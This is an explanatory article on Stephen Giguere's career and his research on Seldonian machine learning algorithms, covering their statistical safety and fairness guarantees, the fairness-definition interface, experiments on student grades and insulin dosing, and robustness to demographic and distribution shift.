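# Stephen Giguere: career and research on machine learning with safety guarantees

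## Who is Stephen Giguere, and what is a Seldonian algorithm?

Stephen Giguere is a computer scientist who works on machine learning algorithms with statistical guarantees of safety and fairness. A machine learning algorithm takes in data and returns a model, which is a rule for making predictions or decisions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Most algorithms search for the model with the smallest average error. Such a model can still be systematically wrong about one group of people, because the search doesn't penalize that pattern of error. Giguere's main subject is the Seldonian algorithm, which lets its user define unsafe behavior and keeps the probability of returning an unsafe model below a limit the user sets. He helped develop the approach as a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he finished in 2021, and continued working on it at the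 University of Texas at Austin.

### Career

Giguere earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at UMass Amherst, according to the front matter of his dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021). The Autonomous Learning Laboratory, a UMass group founded by Andrew Barto, lists him among its doctoral alumni. The lab works on AI safety and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

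Giguere worked on other topics before safety. His record in the computer science bibliography dblp, under *Stephen Giguere 0001* (the number distinguishes him from a namesake at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory), begins in 2013 with a paper on creating digital content from descriptive attributes and two on reinforcement learning. He wrote the two reinforcement learning papers with Sridhar Mahadevan, then a director of Giguere's laboratory, and they published two more papers together, in 2014 and 2017. Philip Thomas, who later became Giguere's adviser, co-wrote two of these four papers. Thomas finished his doctorate in the same laboratory in 2015, so he and Giguere were fellow students first.

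Giguere had changed subjects by 2018, when he and Thomas presented a paper on classification with probabilistic fairness guarantees at FairWare, a workshop on fairness in software. In 2019 he co-authored two larger publications. "Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines", published in *Science*, brought Seldonian algorithms to a wide readership. The other, a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, dealt with contextual bandits, systems that pick one action per case and learn only how that action turned out. Thomas credits Giguere on the project's website with the user interface in both.

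In fall 2019 and spring 2020, Giguere visited the research institute SRI, where Anirban Roy and Susmit Jha advised him on safe machine learning, according to SRI's page *Stephen Giguere*. Thomas describes the topic more specifically as algorithms whose guarantees still hold when the data change between training and use. This is the topic of two of the three technical chapters of the dissertation, which Giguere submitted in May 2021 with Thomas and Yuriy Brun as his directors.

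He then moved to Austin, according to his address on *SOPE*, a 2021 NeurIPS paper by Yuan, Chandak and colleagues on evaluating a new decision rule from old data. He gave the same affiliation in 2022 as first author of *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, with Metevier and colleagues. The latest dated record is an April 2024 preprint by Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, which still lists him in the Austin computer science department. This is weak evidence that he worked there in 2024, since researchers often give the institution where they did the work. His job title at Austin, the dates of his appointment and what he did afterwards are unconfirmed. A postdoctoral position would fit, though the curriculum vitae of Scott Niekum, his senior co-author there, has sections for doctoral and master's students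 but no section for postdocs.

There is no known interview or public statement by Giguere on AI risk. UMass Amherst's press release for the *Science* paper, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, quotes only Thomas. The talks, panels and testimony in *AI Safety Research*, the university's news list for 2019 to 2022, are all by Thomas or Brun.

### Collaborators

Thomas, Niekum and Bruno Castro da Silva, all co-authors of Giguere's, did their doctorates under Barto. When Giguere moved to Texas, he therefore joined another graduate of the same laboratory.

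Thomas led the *Science* paper and worked with Giguere on nearly all of his research on Seldonian algorithms. Brun is a software engineering researcher who studies fairness as a property of software. He co-directed Giguere's dissertation and wrote a 2020 paper with him and others on Fairkit, a tool that helps data scientists train fair models. Da Silva worked with Giguere on the *Science* paper and the 2022 demographic shift paper. He was at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil in 2019 and now co-directs the Amherst laboratory with Thomas. Barto worked with Giguere only on the *Science* paper. Emma Brunskill, of Stanford University, worked on that paper and on the contextual bandit algorithm. Blossom Metevier, a doctoral student in the laboratory, was first author of the bandit paper and second author, after Giguere, of the demographic shift paper. Niekum, who works on robot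 learning and reinforcement learning, co-wrote every paper that lists Giguere's affiliation as Austin.

### What the guarantee says

The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who reasons about safety in probabilities. Asimov's robots, by contrast, obey laws that forbid them to harm a human being. In the UMass Amherst press release, Thomas recalls that the robots in the stories freeze because the laws require certainty, and no robot can be certain that an action will harm nobody.

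The formal version needs four symbols. Let D be the training data and a the learning algorithm, so that a(D) is the model θ that comes out. The user supplies a safety definition g, a function that is above zero when a model behaves unsafely and at most zero when its behavior is acceptable. The user also supplies a failure tolerance δ, say 0.05. The algorithm is Seldonian if

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

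Conventional training has no equivalent of this line. Its only goal is for a(D) to have close to the smallest possible loss, where loss is a measure of error.

The condition constrains the algorithm a and not any one model directly, because the randomness in the formula comes from the data. Once training is over, θ and g(θ) are fixed, though the value of g(θ) may be unknown, and the model is either acceptable or not. Training again on a fresh sample from the same population could produce a different model. If a thousand hospitals each ran the same Seldonian algorithm on their own sample from one population, with δ = 0.05, then on average at most 50 of them would end up with an unsafe model, but the guarantee wouldn't identify which ones.

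Giguere gives two reasons why the guarantee is only probabilistic. The designer of the algorithm does not know g in advance, because the user chooses it at run time. Also, g usually involves an average over a whole population, such as the share of people for whom a prediction is badly wrong, and a finite sample can only provide an estimate of that average.

The approach deliberately leaves g to the user, which is its main difference from the alternatives. Many algorithms with safety guarantees have one definition of safety built in. With hard constraints, the user has to specify which model parameters are allowed, which for a neural network means knowing which of its many weights cause harm. With soft constraints, the user sets a number that trades safety against accuracy, and finding a good value takes trial and analysis. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user describes the bad behavior and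 sets a tolerable failure rate. This shifts the difficulty to the person who designs the algorithm, which Giguere accepts in order to make the method usable by people who are not experts in machine learning.

### Candidate selection and the safety test

The condition does not dictate how to build an algorithm that meets it. Giguere's dissertation uses a two-stage design that earlier Seldonian work had established:

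1. Split the data D into two parts, D_c and D_s.
2. In candidate selection, train a single model θ_c on D_c.
3. In the safety test, use D_s to compute a high-confidence upper bound u on g(θ_c), a number that is at least as large as the true value with probability 1 − δ or more.
4. If u is at most zero, return θ_c. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

The algorithm splits the data because candidate selection searches many models for one that performs well on D_c, and some of that performance is luck. The search doesn't use D_s, so the candidate's results there are an unbiased sample of its behavior, and standard statistical bounds apply.

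The guarantee therefore depends only on the safety test. Candidate selection can be crude, or even badly wrong, without breaking the guarantee. But it affects how accurate the model is and how often the user gets a model at all, so designers put much effort into finding candidates likely to pass the test.

The algorithm must also run the test only once. If 20 unsafe candidates each had a 5% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. A designer who wants to test several models must make each test stricter, which takes more data. Repeatedly reshuffling the same data until a model passes creates the same problem.

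UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* gives two common causes of No Solution Found. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as a model that satisfies several incompatible definitions of fairness. Or the request may be reasonable, but there may be too little data to support it. The user cannot tell from the output alone which cause applies.

Giguere sets g(No Solution Found) to zero so that the formula covers this outcome and returning no model counts as safe. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would therefore satisfy the condition perfectly and be useless. With δ = 0.05, the 95% in the guarantee is the probability, over all runs, of not ending up with an unsafe model, rather than the probability that a returned model is safe. If a task were so hard that every candidate was unsafe, a Seldonian algorithm would return No Solution Found in at least 95% of runs, and any model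 it returned in the remaining runs would be unsafe.

### A worked example

The dissertation illustrates the design with a regression task, in which a model predicts a number. The user wants some bad event, for example a prediction that misses the true value by more than a set amount, to happen in no more than a share τ of cases. Let h(X, θ) equal 1 if model θ causes the bad event on case X, and 0 if not. The safety definition is then

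g(θ) = E[h(X, θ)] − τ,

where E stands for the average over the population. It is above zero exactly when the true rate of bad events exceeds the limit.

Giguere's example splits the data in half, picks the linear model with the smallest mean squared error on the first half, and tests it on the second. The upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers that lie between 0 and 1. With n held-out cases,

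u = (observed rate of bad events) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) − τ.

The middle term is a safety margin for bad luck in the sample. It shrinks as n grows.

Suppose δ = 0.05, the limit is 10%, and the candidate causes the bad event in 6% of the held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out cases, the margin is about 0.039, so u = 0.06 + 0.039 − 0.10 = −0.001. Because u is below zero, the algorithm returns the model. With 500 cases and the same observed rate, the margin is 0.055 and u is +0.015, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. The best single estimate of the true rate is still 6%, well under the limit, but 500 cases are too few to rule out that the model is unsafe at the confidence the user asked for.

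The break-even point is 937 held-out cases. This number rises fairly slowly with the confidence required, but quickly as the model's observed rate approaches the limit. Tightening δ fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.01, raises the requirement only to 1,440 cases, because it depends on the logarithm of δ. An observed rate of 8% instead of 6% halves the gap to the limit and raises the requirement to 3,745 cases, about four times as many. These counts cover only the held-out cases, so with an even split the full dataset must be twice as large.

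Hoeffding's inequality is also very cautious here because it uses nothing about the data except that h stays between 0 and 1. With 1,000 cases, a model whose true rate of bad events is exactly at the 10% limit would pass the test only if it had 61 or fewer bad events, when 100 are expected. The chance of that is below one in ten thousand, although the user agreed to a risk of one in twenty. This extra caution means that the algorithm needs more data and that some runs end in No Solution Found even though a good model was available.

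One remedy is to replace Hoeffding's inequality with a bound based on Student's t-test, which uses the observed spread of the data. In the 500-case example, the margin falls from 0.055 to about 0.018, u drops to roughly −0.022, and the model passes. But the t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. The guarantee is therefore approximate too, and researchers in this area call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian.

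Giguere acknowledges that these algorithms need more data than ones that ignore safety, because holding out data for the test leaves less for training. For applications that cannot accept No Solution Found, he suggests that an algorithm built around one specific safety definition may be the better choice. Both versions of the bound also assume that the held-out cases are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used. If that population changes after training, u bounds the wrong quantity. Giguere worked on this problem with Jha at SRI.

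## What did he contribute to the 2019 Science paper?

Giguere's interface for the paper's classification algorithm, which sorts cases into categories, lets users type in their own definition of unfair behavior. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) had already presented the framework and two of the three experiments. Giguere and Brun joined as authors in 2019, when the paper added the classification algorithm, its typed interface and a comparison with two rival fairness methods.

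### The argument

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues state the Seldonian condition for any number of safety definitions at once. The designer looks for the algorithm a with the highest score f(a), a measure of its usefulness, subject to

Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Each i stands for one safety definition with its own failure tolerance. The tolerances apply separately, so a user who sets two of them to 0.05 each accepts up to a 10% chance that the model violates at least one of the two definitions.

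This requires the designer to state the goal, build an interface through which users supply g, and write an algorithm that works for every g the interface accepts. Giguere's contribution was to the interface. The authors present the framework as their main result and the algorithms as proof of principle. They exclude from its scope giving machines human values and preventing harm that the user never thought of.

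### Predicting students' grades

The first experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Each algorithm used nine entrance exam scores to predict a student's grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters of university. The measure of unfairness was the gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women.

Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues reported the resulting gaps, on a four-point scale, as 0.28 grade points for linear regression and 0.27 for both a small neural network and a random forest. They required their quasi-Seldonian algorithm to keep the gap within 0.05, with δ = 0.05. The basic version had a gap of 0.03, and two variants that also penalized unfairness during training had gaps of 0.03 and 0.00. The mean squared error was "slightly higher" than with the standard methods.

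The algorithm never returned No Solution Found in 43,303 training runs. Each run left out one student and trained on the rest, so any two runs shared all but one of their training cases. The experiment therefore shows that the method worked on this dataset, but it is weak evidence of how often the method would fail on new datasets.

An artificial example in the 2017 paper shows how such a gap can arise without any prejudice in the data. Two groups of job applicants have average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate straight line predicts an aptitude of (2/3)x for a résumé score of x, because the noise makes extreme scores unreliable. The stronger group's average prediction is therefore 2/3, which is too low by 1/3, and the weaker group's is too high by the same amount. This produces a gap of 0.67, even though the groups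 are equally large, the records are accurate and the algorithm never sees which group an applicant belongs to. More data would not help, because this is already the best line.

In the classification experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's GPA would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Thomas and colleagues compared their Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms with two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, over 250 trials. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five definitions, and they did so without a significant loss of accuracy.

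Part of that advantage is a wider range of fairness definitions. Giguere notes that the method behind Fairlearn handles only definitions that are linear in the underlying averages, which excludes rules about ratios. A tutorial on Seldonian ML, the website of a later software toolkit, repeats the experiment with 50 trials per data size to reproduce the general trends rather than the identical results. The tutorial also comes from UMass, so it is not an independent replication.

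### Dosing insulin

The third experiment applied the framework to reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a standard formula sets the dose:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + (meal size) / CR.

CF and CR are personal settings that a doctor estimates and later adjusts. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm had to improve the settings using past daily records, while limiting the probability of choosing settings that made low blood sugar more common. The user needs to know how to recognize a bad day in the records, but not which settings are dangerous.

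The 2017 version, which gives the fullest account, used one virtual patient in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The doctor's initial range contained both good and harmful settings. The algorithm estimated from the same records how each of 27 narrower ranges within it would perform. Because it tested many ranges on one dataset, it divided δ by 28, with one share for each narrower range and one for the doctor's range.

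A standard algorithm without the safety condition often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized low readings. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, but it needed more data. Thomas and colleagues reported that it began to return new settings frequently after 100 to 150 days of data, while the standard algorithm became safe at least 95% of the time after about 75. Avoiding harmful settings in every trial also depended on a second, approximate patient model that reduced the noise in the estimates. Without that model, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes chose harmful settings, though with a probability well below 5%.

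These results come from simulation, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the group wasn't ready to test the algorithm on real people.

### How the interface works

Early Seldonian algorithms required g to be a single average minus a limit, such as the false-positive rate for women minus 0.1. A difference between two groups could fit this form if the designer paired each man with a woman, at the cost of discarding unpaired cases. A ratio could not. Giguere replaced the single average with any formula f built from several:

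g(θ) = f( φ₁(θ), …, φₖ(θ) ), where φⱼ(θ) = E[ hⱼ | cⱼ ].

Each φ is a conditional average: the average of some quantity h over the cases that meet a condition c. The positive rate for women, for instance, is the average of the model's yes-or-no predictions (counted as 1 or 0) over all women. The formula can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute values, maxima and minima. UMass Amherst gives this example of what a user might type, where FN is the false-negative rate:

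|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1.

The program turns the definition into a bound in four steps:

1. A parser converts the text into a tree. The leaves are numbers and conditional averages, and each branching point is an operation such as division.
2. For each average, the program selects the held-out cases that meet the condition and computes a confidence interval that misses the true value with probability at most δ/k.
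3. Interval arithmetic combines these intervals, moving up the tree one operation at a time.
4. The upper end of the final interval is the bound that the safety test compares with zero.

Dividing δ by k keeps the total risk within the user's tolerance. If each of k intervals has at most a δ/k chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. When all of them are right, the final interval must contain g(θ).

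Most rules of interval arithmetic are simple. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d]. Division takes more care. Suppose v₁ lies in [a₁, b₁] and v₂ in [a₂, b₂], and the second interval doesn't include zero. Then 1/v₂ lies in [1/b₂, 1/a₂]. Dividing by v₂ means multiplying by 1/v₂, and the product of two intervals has its extremes at their endpoints. So v₁/v₂ lies between the smallest and the largest of

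a₁/a₂, a₁/b₂, b₁/a₂, b₁/b₂.

If the interval for v₂ does include zero, the ratio has no finite bound and the test fails.

The dissertation prints a₁/b₁ in place of a₁/a₂, apparently by mistake. For positive quantities this is harmless. It can only widen the interval, because the list still includes the true extremes, a₁/b₂ and b₁/a₂. But if v₁ can be negative, a₁/a₂ may be the lowest value, and the printed rule can give an interval that is too narrow.

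### The 80% rule

A guideline from US employment law shows the interface at work. Under the 80% rule, a selection process is suspect if one group's positive rate is less than 80% of another's. With positive rates p and q for two groups, the safety definition is

g = 0.8 − min( p/q, q/p ).

Suppose the data place p in [0.40, 0.50] and q in [0.45, 0.55]. Then:

- p/q lies in [0.40/0.55, 0.50/0.45] = [0.727, 1.111].
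- q/p lies in [0.45/0.50, 0.55/0.40] = [0.900, 1.375].
- The smaller of the two lies in [0.727, 1.111].
- g lies in [−0.311, 0.073].

The upper end is above zero, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found, even though the ratio at the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.50, is 0.9, which satisfies the rule comfortably. With δ = 0.05 and Hoeffding's inequality, intervals this narrow require 877 held-out people in each group. For the model to pass with the same midpoints, the algorithm would need about 2,840 in each.

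The lower end, −0.311, is impossible. The smaller of a ratio and its inverse can never exceed 1, so g can't fall below −0.2. Interval arithmetic gives this impossible value because it treats p/q and q/p as unrelated. The error doesn't affect the safety test here, which uses only the upper end, but in other formulas the same error inflates the upper end too. Giguere's example is the sum of an average and its own negative, which is always zero. If the average lies in [0.4, 0.6], interval arithmetic puts the sum between −0.2 and 0.2.

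### Testing the bounds

To check how often the bounds hold, Giguere used records of 5,278 people convicted of crimes. The news organization ProPublica had published them in its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting who will reoffend. He trained one model on all the records and then treated them as the entire population, so that he could calculate the true value of g exactly. Next he drew 1,000 random datasets of 1,000 cases each and computed a bound from each one, with δ = 0.05. He did this for five definitions of fairness between white and non-white people:

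| Definition | What it compares | Limit | Allowed error per interval (δ/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Positive rates | Difference of 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Disparate impact | Positive rates | Ratio of 0.8 | 0.025 |
| Equal opportunity | False-negative rates | Difference of 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rates | Difference of 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Differences adding up to 0.1 | 0.0125 |

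In every experiment, at least 95% of the bounds were above the true value. (The formulas printed for equal opportunity and predictive equality seem to have traded places, but the test covered both.)

For Hoeffding's inequality, this mainly confirms that the program does what the theory predicts. The result is more informative for the bounds based on Student's t-test, because their guarantee is only approximate. Those bounds were also closer to the true value under all five definitions. However, a bound can pass this test by being far too high, and both kinds were loose under equalized odds. That definition combines four averages, so each interval must be wider and interval arithmetic can lose information at more steps.

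### The contextual bandit paper

Giguere's interface for the NeurIPS 2019 paper handled a different kind of data, in which each record holds a context, the action taken and the reward that followed. Users again define unfairness with a formula over averages of such records. Metevier, Giguere and their co-authors applied the algorithm to real data on three problems: predicting who will repay a loan, predicting who will commit another crime, and choosing how to change an online tutorial so that students do better. According to Thomas, Sarah Brockman ran a user study for the tutorial problem, in which the algorithm had to avoid changes that helped the majority of students at the expense of a protected minority.

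### Other ways of constraining a learning algorithm

Giguere argues for the framework by comparing it with four older approaches. In the job applicant example, using hard constraints would require the user to allow only the lines with a small enough gap, but nobody can tell which lines those are without knowing the true distribution of applicants.

With soft constraints, or penalty terms, the algorithm maximizes something like accuracy − λg(θ), and the 2017 experiments show how hard it is to choose λ. In the job applicant example, λ had to be between 4 and 5 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. In the student data, λ = 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while λ = 1 cut it to 0.04. By contrast, a user can understand a limit of 0.05 grade points before seeing any results. The student result at λ = 1 shows that a well-chosen penalty can remove most of the unfairness, but a penalty doesn't limit the chance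 of failure, which Thomas and colleagues judged to be above 5% even at that setting.

Multi-objective methods find all the models with the best trade-offs between goals such as accuracy and fairness. The user must still pick one, with no assurance that it is safe on new data.

Chance constraints come closest to the Seldonian condition. They require Pr( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ, where W stands for the random circumstances in which the model will be used. This probability is over W for a fixed model, whereas the probability in the Seldonian condition is over the random training data given to an algorithm. Standard chance-constrained methods also require the user to know the distribution of W. Some variants use samples instead, and Giguere accepts that existing Seldonian algorithms are a special case of that approach.

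A designer can use penalties or multi-objective methods in candidate selection and add a safety test afterwards, as in the two penalized variants in the grade experiment. A badly chosen λ then lowers accuracy or leads to more refusals, but the limit on unsafe models still holds. The objection to these methods therefore applies mostly when they are used without a test on held-out data.

That test increases the amount of data needed. In the job applicant example, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 applicants before it returned a model more than half the time, while the version based on the t-test needed about 1,500. When the algorithm returns no model, Thomas and colleagues recommend using the existing decision rule, which helps only where one exists. They reject the idea that a shortage of data justifies going back to methods with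 no guarantee.

### Corrupted data

Pinar Ozisik, a doctoral student in computer security at UMass, raised a more serious objection. She showed that Seldonian algorithms, especially those for reinforcement learning, are not robust to tampering. According to Thomas, the algorithm can violate its guarantees "significantly" if an attacker changes some of the data or an accident corrupts it.

The reason is that the safety test relies on the held-out records being accurate. In the earlier example, with a limit of 10% on bad events and 1,000 held-out cases, a model passes if it has 61 bad events or fewer. A model with a true rate of 12% would typically have about 120 and fail. An attacker could make it pass by relabeling 59 of those events as harmless, which means changing about 6% of the records. Collecting more data of the same quality would not help, because the problem is incorrect records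 rather than chance variation in the sample. In response, Ozisik started developing Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms that can withstand both accidental corruption and deliberate attacks.

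## How did he try to keep guarantees valid when the population changes?

A safety test on accurate records can still give a wrong result if the population later changes. Giguere calls existing Seldonian guarantees "extremely brittle" because they stop applying if the data met in use differs at all from the training data. A small change doesn't usually make a model unsafe, especially if the model was far below the limit, but the user can't tell from the output how much the population could change before the model became unsafe.

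Giguere's dissertation takes up the topic of his SRI visit and covers two cases. In the first, the user can name the variable whose distribution will change, such as race. In the second, the user can only give a limit on the overall size of the change.

### Demographic shift

Let X be the information a model uses, Y the true outcome, and S the attribute that the safety definition refers to, such as sex. Let T be the demographic attribute whose proportions may change. Primes mark the same quantities after training, when the model is in use. Demographic shift means that

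Pr(T′ = t) ≠ Pr(T = t) for at least one group t,

Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) = Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) for every group t.

The groups may grow or shrink, but the mix of people within each group must stay the same. T and S can be the same attribute or different ones. A fairness rule about sex can fail when only racial proportions change. If a model treats women worse mainly within one racial group, the overall gap between the sexes widens as that group's share of the population grows.

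Researchers had already studied two similar assumptions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes, but the probability of each outcome Y for a given X stays the same. Under label shift, the distribution of Y changes, but the distribution of X among people with a given outcome stays the same. Giguere's version allows the changing variable to be something other than X or Y, because safety definitions often involve attributes that the model never uses.

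### Reweighting the training data

The user wants to know the average of some quantity h, such as the rate of bad events, in a population that has supplied no data. Let pₜ be group t's share in training and qₜ its share in use. Then

E[h′] = Σₜ qₜ E[h′ | T′ = t]

= Σₜ qₜ E[h | T = t]

= Σₜ pₜ (qₜ / pₜ) E[h | T = t]

= E[ w(T) h ], where w(t) = qₜ / pₜ.

The first line splits the new average by group. The second assumes that nothing changes within a group, and the third multiplies and divides by pₜ. The result is an average over the training population, with each person weighted by how much more or less common their group will become. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It requires the training data to include every group expected in use, because weighting can't make up for a group with no records.

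For a conditional average, such as a false-positive rate, the weight compares each group's share among the people who meet the condition C:

w(t) = Pr(T′ = t | C′) / Pr(T = t | C).

The user doesn't have to supply the new shares among these people. Bayes' theorem gives them from the overall shares qₜ and the fraction of each group that meets the condition, which the training data can supply:

Pr(T′ = t | C′) = Pr(C | T = t) qₜ / Σₛ Pr(C | T = s) qₛ.

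Suppose a model causes a bad event for 5% of group A and 20% of group B, and the user's limit is 10%.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall rate of bad events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of bad events | 5% | 20% | |
| Share in training | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Share in use | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 | |

The model becomes unsafe even though it treats each group as it did before. With 4,000 held-out cases, δ = 0.05 and an observed rate of 0.08, the ordinary Hoeffding test adds a margin of 0.019 and returns the model because the total is just under 0.10.

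The reweighted test correctly estimates the new rate at 12.5%, but it needs a wider margin. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the values being averaged. A bad event in group B now counts as 2.5 instead of 1, so the margin becomes 2.5 times as wide, or 0.048. The upper bound on g is 0.125 + 0.048 − 0.10 = 0.073, which is above zero, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

That is the right answer here, but the wider margin also makes it harder for good models to pass. A model with bad-event rates of 4% in group A and 8% in group B has an overall rate of 4.8% before the shift and 6% after it, so it is acceptable in both populations. If the observed rates match these, the ordinary test needs 554 held-out cases to pass the model, while the reweighted test needs 5,852. The version based on Student's t-test would need only about 190, but these would include about three bad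 events from group B, each with a weight of 2.5, which is too few to trust the bell-curve approximation.

### When the new proportions are uncertain

Users rarely know future proportions exactly, so Giguere lets them give a range for each group's share. The algorithm then searches all combinations of shares that add up to 100% for the one with the highest upper bound. If that bound is at most zero, the model passes for every population within those ranges.

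His experiments set the ranges with a factor α between 0 and 1:

(1 − α)pₜ ≤ qₜ ≤ (1 − α)pₜ + α.

The proportions can't change when α = 0 and can take any value when α = 1. For the 80/20 population, α = 0.3 lets group A's share fall to 56% and group B's rise to 44%. The first model's rate of bad events would then reach 11.6%, so the model would still fail.

No simple formula gives the maximum, partly because the Hoeffding margin depends on the largest weight and can change abruptly as the proportions vary. Giguere therefore uses a numerical optimizer that provably converges to the global maximum. If the optimizer stops early, it could still return a value slightly below the true maximum, which would weaken the guarantee.

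For safety definitions with several averages, the algorithm finds a worst-case interval for each average separately and combines the intervals using the interval arithmetic from his interface. The result is valid but conservative, because when the algorithm compares men's and women's positive rates, it may use one racial mix for the men and a different one for the women, even though the two mixes could never occur together.

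### Tests on student data

Giguere reused the Brazilian student records from the *Science* paper and its task of predicting whether a student's GPA would exceed 3.0. He used the same five kinds of fairness definition as in his tests of the interface. The definitions concerned sex, while the population's racial makeup changed, and α was 0.3.

Each trial had three steps:

1. Draw a random training set from the student records, with replacement.
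2. Train linear models with four algorithms: the standard Seldonian algorithm and the new one, each in a Hoeffding version and a t-test version.
3. For each model, find the racial proportions within the allowed ranges that make it most unfair, and calculate its true fairness and accuracy under them.

The third step is harsher than most real changes would be, because it picks the worst case for each model individually. It also keeps the shift within the user's assumptions by design, so the tests check the mathematics and the program but not whether a real user could choose suitable ranges.

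The standard algorithms returned fair models for the original population, but after the shift their models were unfair in more than 5% of trials under all five definitions. The new t-test version returned models that stayed fair, though it generally needed more data and its models were less accurate. The new Hoeffding version never returned a model.

The version with an exact guarantee was too cautious to be useful, and the t-test version, which did return models, has only an approximate guarantee. Experimental evidence for the t-test version is therefore important, but it is limited, because Giguere ran only 25 trials per experiment. Even if all 25 results were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%, more than twice the usual tolerance of 5%.

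Giguere also asked whether the loss of accuracy was unavoidable. He used full knowledge of the population to search for the most accurate linear model that would stay fair after the shift. It was generally about five percentage points less accurate than the best model that only had to be fair before the shift. His algorithm's models were much less accurate than either.

His explanation is that the best robust models lie very close to the limit. For predictive equality, which compares false-positive rates, the best model for the original population had g ≈ −0.0126, while the best model under the shift had g ≈ −0.0021. For the robust model to pass, the safety test's margin would have to be six times smaller. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so passing would require about 36 times as much data, even without the extra variation that the weights introduce.

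### The 2022 paper

Giguere published the demographic shift method with Metevier, Brun, da Silva, Thomas and Niekum in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They named the algorithms Shifty and tested them on US census records as well as the student data, so the evidence depends less on a single population. As in the dissertation, models from existing methods became unfair after the shift, while Shifty's models stayed fair.

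A later paper, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), credits "Chandak et al. (2022)" with extending Seldonian algorithms to demographic shift. This appears to be a mistake, since Chandak is not an author of the ICLR paper.

### General distribution shift

Sometimes no single variable explains the change. A new camera, for example, can alter images in many small ways. For such cases Giguere asks the user for one number, a limit on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q:

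KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln( Q(z) / P(z) ).

The sum runs over all possible cases z. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives more weight to cases that were rare under P. If Q includes cases that were impossible under P, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit on it allows for entirely new kinds of data.

A limit on the divergence also limits how far any average can move. Let μ be the average of h under P, and suppose KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε. Then for every c > 0,

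E_Q[h] − μ ≤ ( ε + ln E_P[ exp( c(h − μ) ) ] ) / c.

The bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result that relates averages under two distributions to the divergence between them. The bound holds for every positive c, so the algorithm can choose the c that gives the lowest value. The logarithm reflects how much h varies under P. If h doesn't vary, the bound is zero and the average can't change.

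Other researchers had already proved this bound, but it requires complete knowledge of P. Giguere made it usable in a safety test with two changes. He restricted h to a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1, so that the algorithm needs only the probability of each value and can ignore the rest of a complicated dataset. He then replaced the unknown probabilities with the worst ones compatible with an ordinary high-confidence bound. For a yes-or-no event, the algorithm first computes an upper bound U on the training rate and then finds the highest rate q that satisfies

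q ln(q / U) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / (1 − U) ) ≤ ε.

Few users could choose ε directly. Giguere shows that they can instead state that no event will become more than β times as likely as it was in training. Then Q(z)/P(z) is never above β, so the divergence is at most ln β. His experiments used β = 1.2, which gives ε = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182.

This conversion discards a lot of information. If a bad event has a training rate of 8%, the user's statement implies that the rate can rise to at most 9.6%, but a KL limit of 0.182 would allow about 28.5%. With a 10% limit on bad events, the algorithm would reject the model even if the 8% rate were known exactly, although the user's assumption is enough to show that the model is safe. A model would pass only if its training rate were below about 0.7%.

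### Tests of the general method

The experiments again used the student data, this time without race. After training, Giguere searched for the distribution that made each model most unfair without making any student more than 1.2 times as likely to appear. The standard algorithms' models were often unfair after the shift, while the new algorithms' models stayed fair. The new algorithms needed more data to return models consistently, though Giguere did not consider the increase prohibitive.

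He tested three fairness definitions: demographic parity, disparate impact and equal opportunity. The formula printed for equal opportunity is again the one for false-positive rates. He left out predictive equality this time, so if the program used that formula, no test covered false negatives.

The accuracy results are harder to explain than those from the demographic shift tests. In all but one experiment, the best linear model that stayed fair after the shift was almost as accurate as the best one that was fair only before it. Accurate, robust models existed, but the algorithm didn't return them. Giguere suggests that limited data was the cause and expects accuracy to improve with more data.

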